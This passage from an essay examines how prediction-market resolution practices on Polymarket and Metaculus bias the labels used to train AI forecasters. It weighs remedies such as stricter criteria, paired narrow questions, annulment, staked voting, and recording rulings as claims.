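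The resemblance is closest when a resolver relies on an inaccurate source. For example, a question might be whether an epidemic will kill more than 10,000 people, with a health ministry's count deciding the answer. A predictor may have good evidence from hospitals that deaths will pass 10,000, and equally good evidence that the ministry will report 6,000. Its best forecast is then a probability close to zero. A reader who hasn't studied the criteria will think the epidemic is mild, even though the predictor has evidence that it isn't. To train the predictor to report the real toll, a developer would need labels from someone who knew it.

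### Fixing the criteria in advance

The obvious remedy is to write better criteria. Metaculus tells authors to define their terms, consider edge cases and name a fallback in case a source disappears. It strongly discourages changing a question once forecasting has begun. Defining a suit as a matching jacket and trousers, with or without a tie, would have prevented much of the argument about Zelenskyy's clothes.

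This moves the choice from the resolver to the author of the criteria. The choice is then at least visible in the text, so a predictor can take it into account and a reader can object to it. But the author has to foresee the borderline case. The Venezuela criteria were fairly careful, and their author may still not have imagined that troops would capture a president and leave.

Wen and colleagues tested whether models could predict disputes from the text of a market's rules. On equal numbers of disputed and undisputed markets, the best of four models was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers infer that disputes come mostly from unexpected events and conflicting reports rather than careless wording. A different prompt or a model trained for the task might do better, but the result suggests that screening questions in advance will miss many that are later disputed.

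Clarifications fill the gaps later, but they can reveal later events to a predictor in training. Nechepurenko found 1,549 clarifications from market creators, compared with about 185,000 questions. Most came after the question had entered UMA's system but before anyone had proposed an answer. The Venezuela clarification mentions the mission to capture Maduro and says that it doesn't count. If a developer downloads the finished text and asks the predictor for a forecast as of December 2025, the text reveals both the raid and the ruling, which came after that date. Developers can prevent this by using the criteria as they stood on the forecast date.

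### Keeping authors and bettors away from the ruling

Metaculus bars authors from resolving their own questions, so one person's view of a subject cannot influence both the wording and the label. The platform's administrators still make the ruling, so the same rule would not have changed Polymarket's role in the Venezuela dispute.

Even separate resolvers have habits that a predictor can learn. A small team that rules consistently is fairer to forecasters than a changing crowd of voters, but its habits are easier to learn. If the same administrators have resolved every borderline case for years, usually as no, the predictor will predict no in such cases. When rulings vary unpredictably from one voter to the next, the predictor learns something closer to the average view.

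Liu and colleagues propose a way to deter voters with money at stake from supporting a false ruling. Before a vote, their system would require voters to put up tokens worth at least as much as anyone could gain from a false ruling. Anyone could then post a bond to appeal the ruling to a second, more trusted group of reviewers, and voters who had supported a wrong answer would lose their tokens. In a simulation using past Polymarket data and moderate assumptions about the cost of checking evidence, 99% of the markets that met the token requirement needed rewards of no more than about $120 to attract enough voters.

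This should help with cases like the mineral deal, where a reviewer could establish that no agreement existed. It would help much less with the dispute over the suit, because reviewers would face the same undefined word as the voters, and it would be hard to justify taking tokens from people for a reasonable reading of it.

### Asking several questions about one concept

Metaculus recommends asking several narrow questions about a concept that is hard to define. For example, an author can replace the question of whether the United States will decline as a world power with questions about its rank in national income, the dollar's share of foreign reserves and the size of the federal debt.

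The same approach can expose borderline outcomes. In the earlier example, an author could write a strict question that only a clear yes satisfies and a broad one that borderline outcomes also satisfy. The best forecasts are 0.20 and 0.50, and the 0.30 difference is the probability of a borderline outcome. For Venezuela, the broad question might have been whether US troops would enter the country by force, and the strict one whether they would hold any territory there for a week. After the raid, the broad question would have resolved yes and the strict one no, with little room for argument, and readers could decide for themselves which question matched what they meant by "invade".

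For an ordinary forecaster, this seems the most useful remedy for an ambiguous word because it needs no new training method. Its drawbacks are practical, since each concept takes more work to write and resolve, and the author still has to decide what the strict and broad definitions include.

### Annulling unclear questions

A resolver can also refuse to rule, as Metaculus does when it annuls a question. Annulling the question keeps a doubtful ruling out of the labels, but it changes which outcomes the predictor learns from.

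If the resolver annuls every borderline case in the example, only the clear outcomes remain, and the best forecast is the chance of a yes given a clear outcome, which is 0.20/0.70, or about 0.29. The predictor is then not trained on borderline cases, and its forecasts don't indicate when one is likely. If the resolver annuls only some borderline cases, its opinions again influence the forecast, through its choice of which ones to annul.

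| What the resolver does with borderline outcomes | Best forecast |
|---|---|
| Rules 90% of them yes | 0.47 |
| Annuls half and rules the rest yes | 0.41 |
| Records all of them as halfway between yes and no | 0.35 |
| Annuls all of them | 0.29 |
| Annuls half and rules the rest no | 0.24 |
| Rules 10% of them yes | 0.23 |

Polymarket's system allows a halfway answer, which pays both sides equally. If the chances are 20% yes, 50% no and 30% unclear, the best single forecast is 0.35, which doesn't show how likely a borderline outcome is. A developer could instead make "unclear" a third answer and score all three probabilities, so that the predictor would do best by reporting each one. The resolver would still decide which outcomes are unclear, but would no longer have to resolve them as yes or no.

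### Recording the ruling as a claim

Scientist AI's contextualization is a more radical remedy. The dataset would record the fact that UMA's token holders ruled yes on the mineral deal, but leave open whether Ukraine had agreed to one. The predictor could then weigh the ruling against other evidence.

Suppose the news reports alone make an agreement 2% likely. Suppose also that token holders rule yes 95% of the time when there is an agreement and 10% of the time when there isn't. After a yes ruling, the probability of an agreement is

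(0.02 × 0.95) / (0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.10) ≈ 0.16

An ordinary forecaster's training would treat the agreement as certain. The predictor that treats the ruling as a claim still gives the agreement a low probability. To do this well, it needs a good estimate of how often token holders rule yes when there is no agreement, and it can get one only if other records show which past rulings were wrong.

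Treating the ruling as a claim works less well for the suit, because there is no hidden fact to find. The predictor could know exactly what Zelenskyy wore and still not know whether to call it a suit. Bengio and colleagues expect a statement's meaning to come from the way many sources use it, but here the sources disagreed. A probability near 50% would then reflect disagreement about what counts as a suit, which a reader could easily mistake for uncertainty about what he wore.

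If the dataset never records the event itself, a developer can't score forecasts of it against an outcome, and that scoring is the main attraction of outcome-based training. The Scientist AI Predictor would need its own training target, the posterior, and nobody has yet shown that training on it works at scale.

Developers of ordinary forecasters can adopt a modest version now by wording the question to match the label. "Will Polymarket's Venezuela market resolve yes under these criteria?" accurately describes what the predictor learned to forecast. Most readers would rather know whether there will be an invasion, but they would at least see that the forecast answers a different question.
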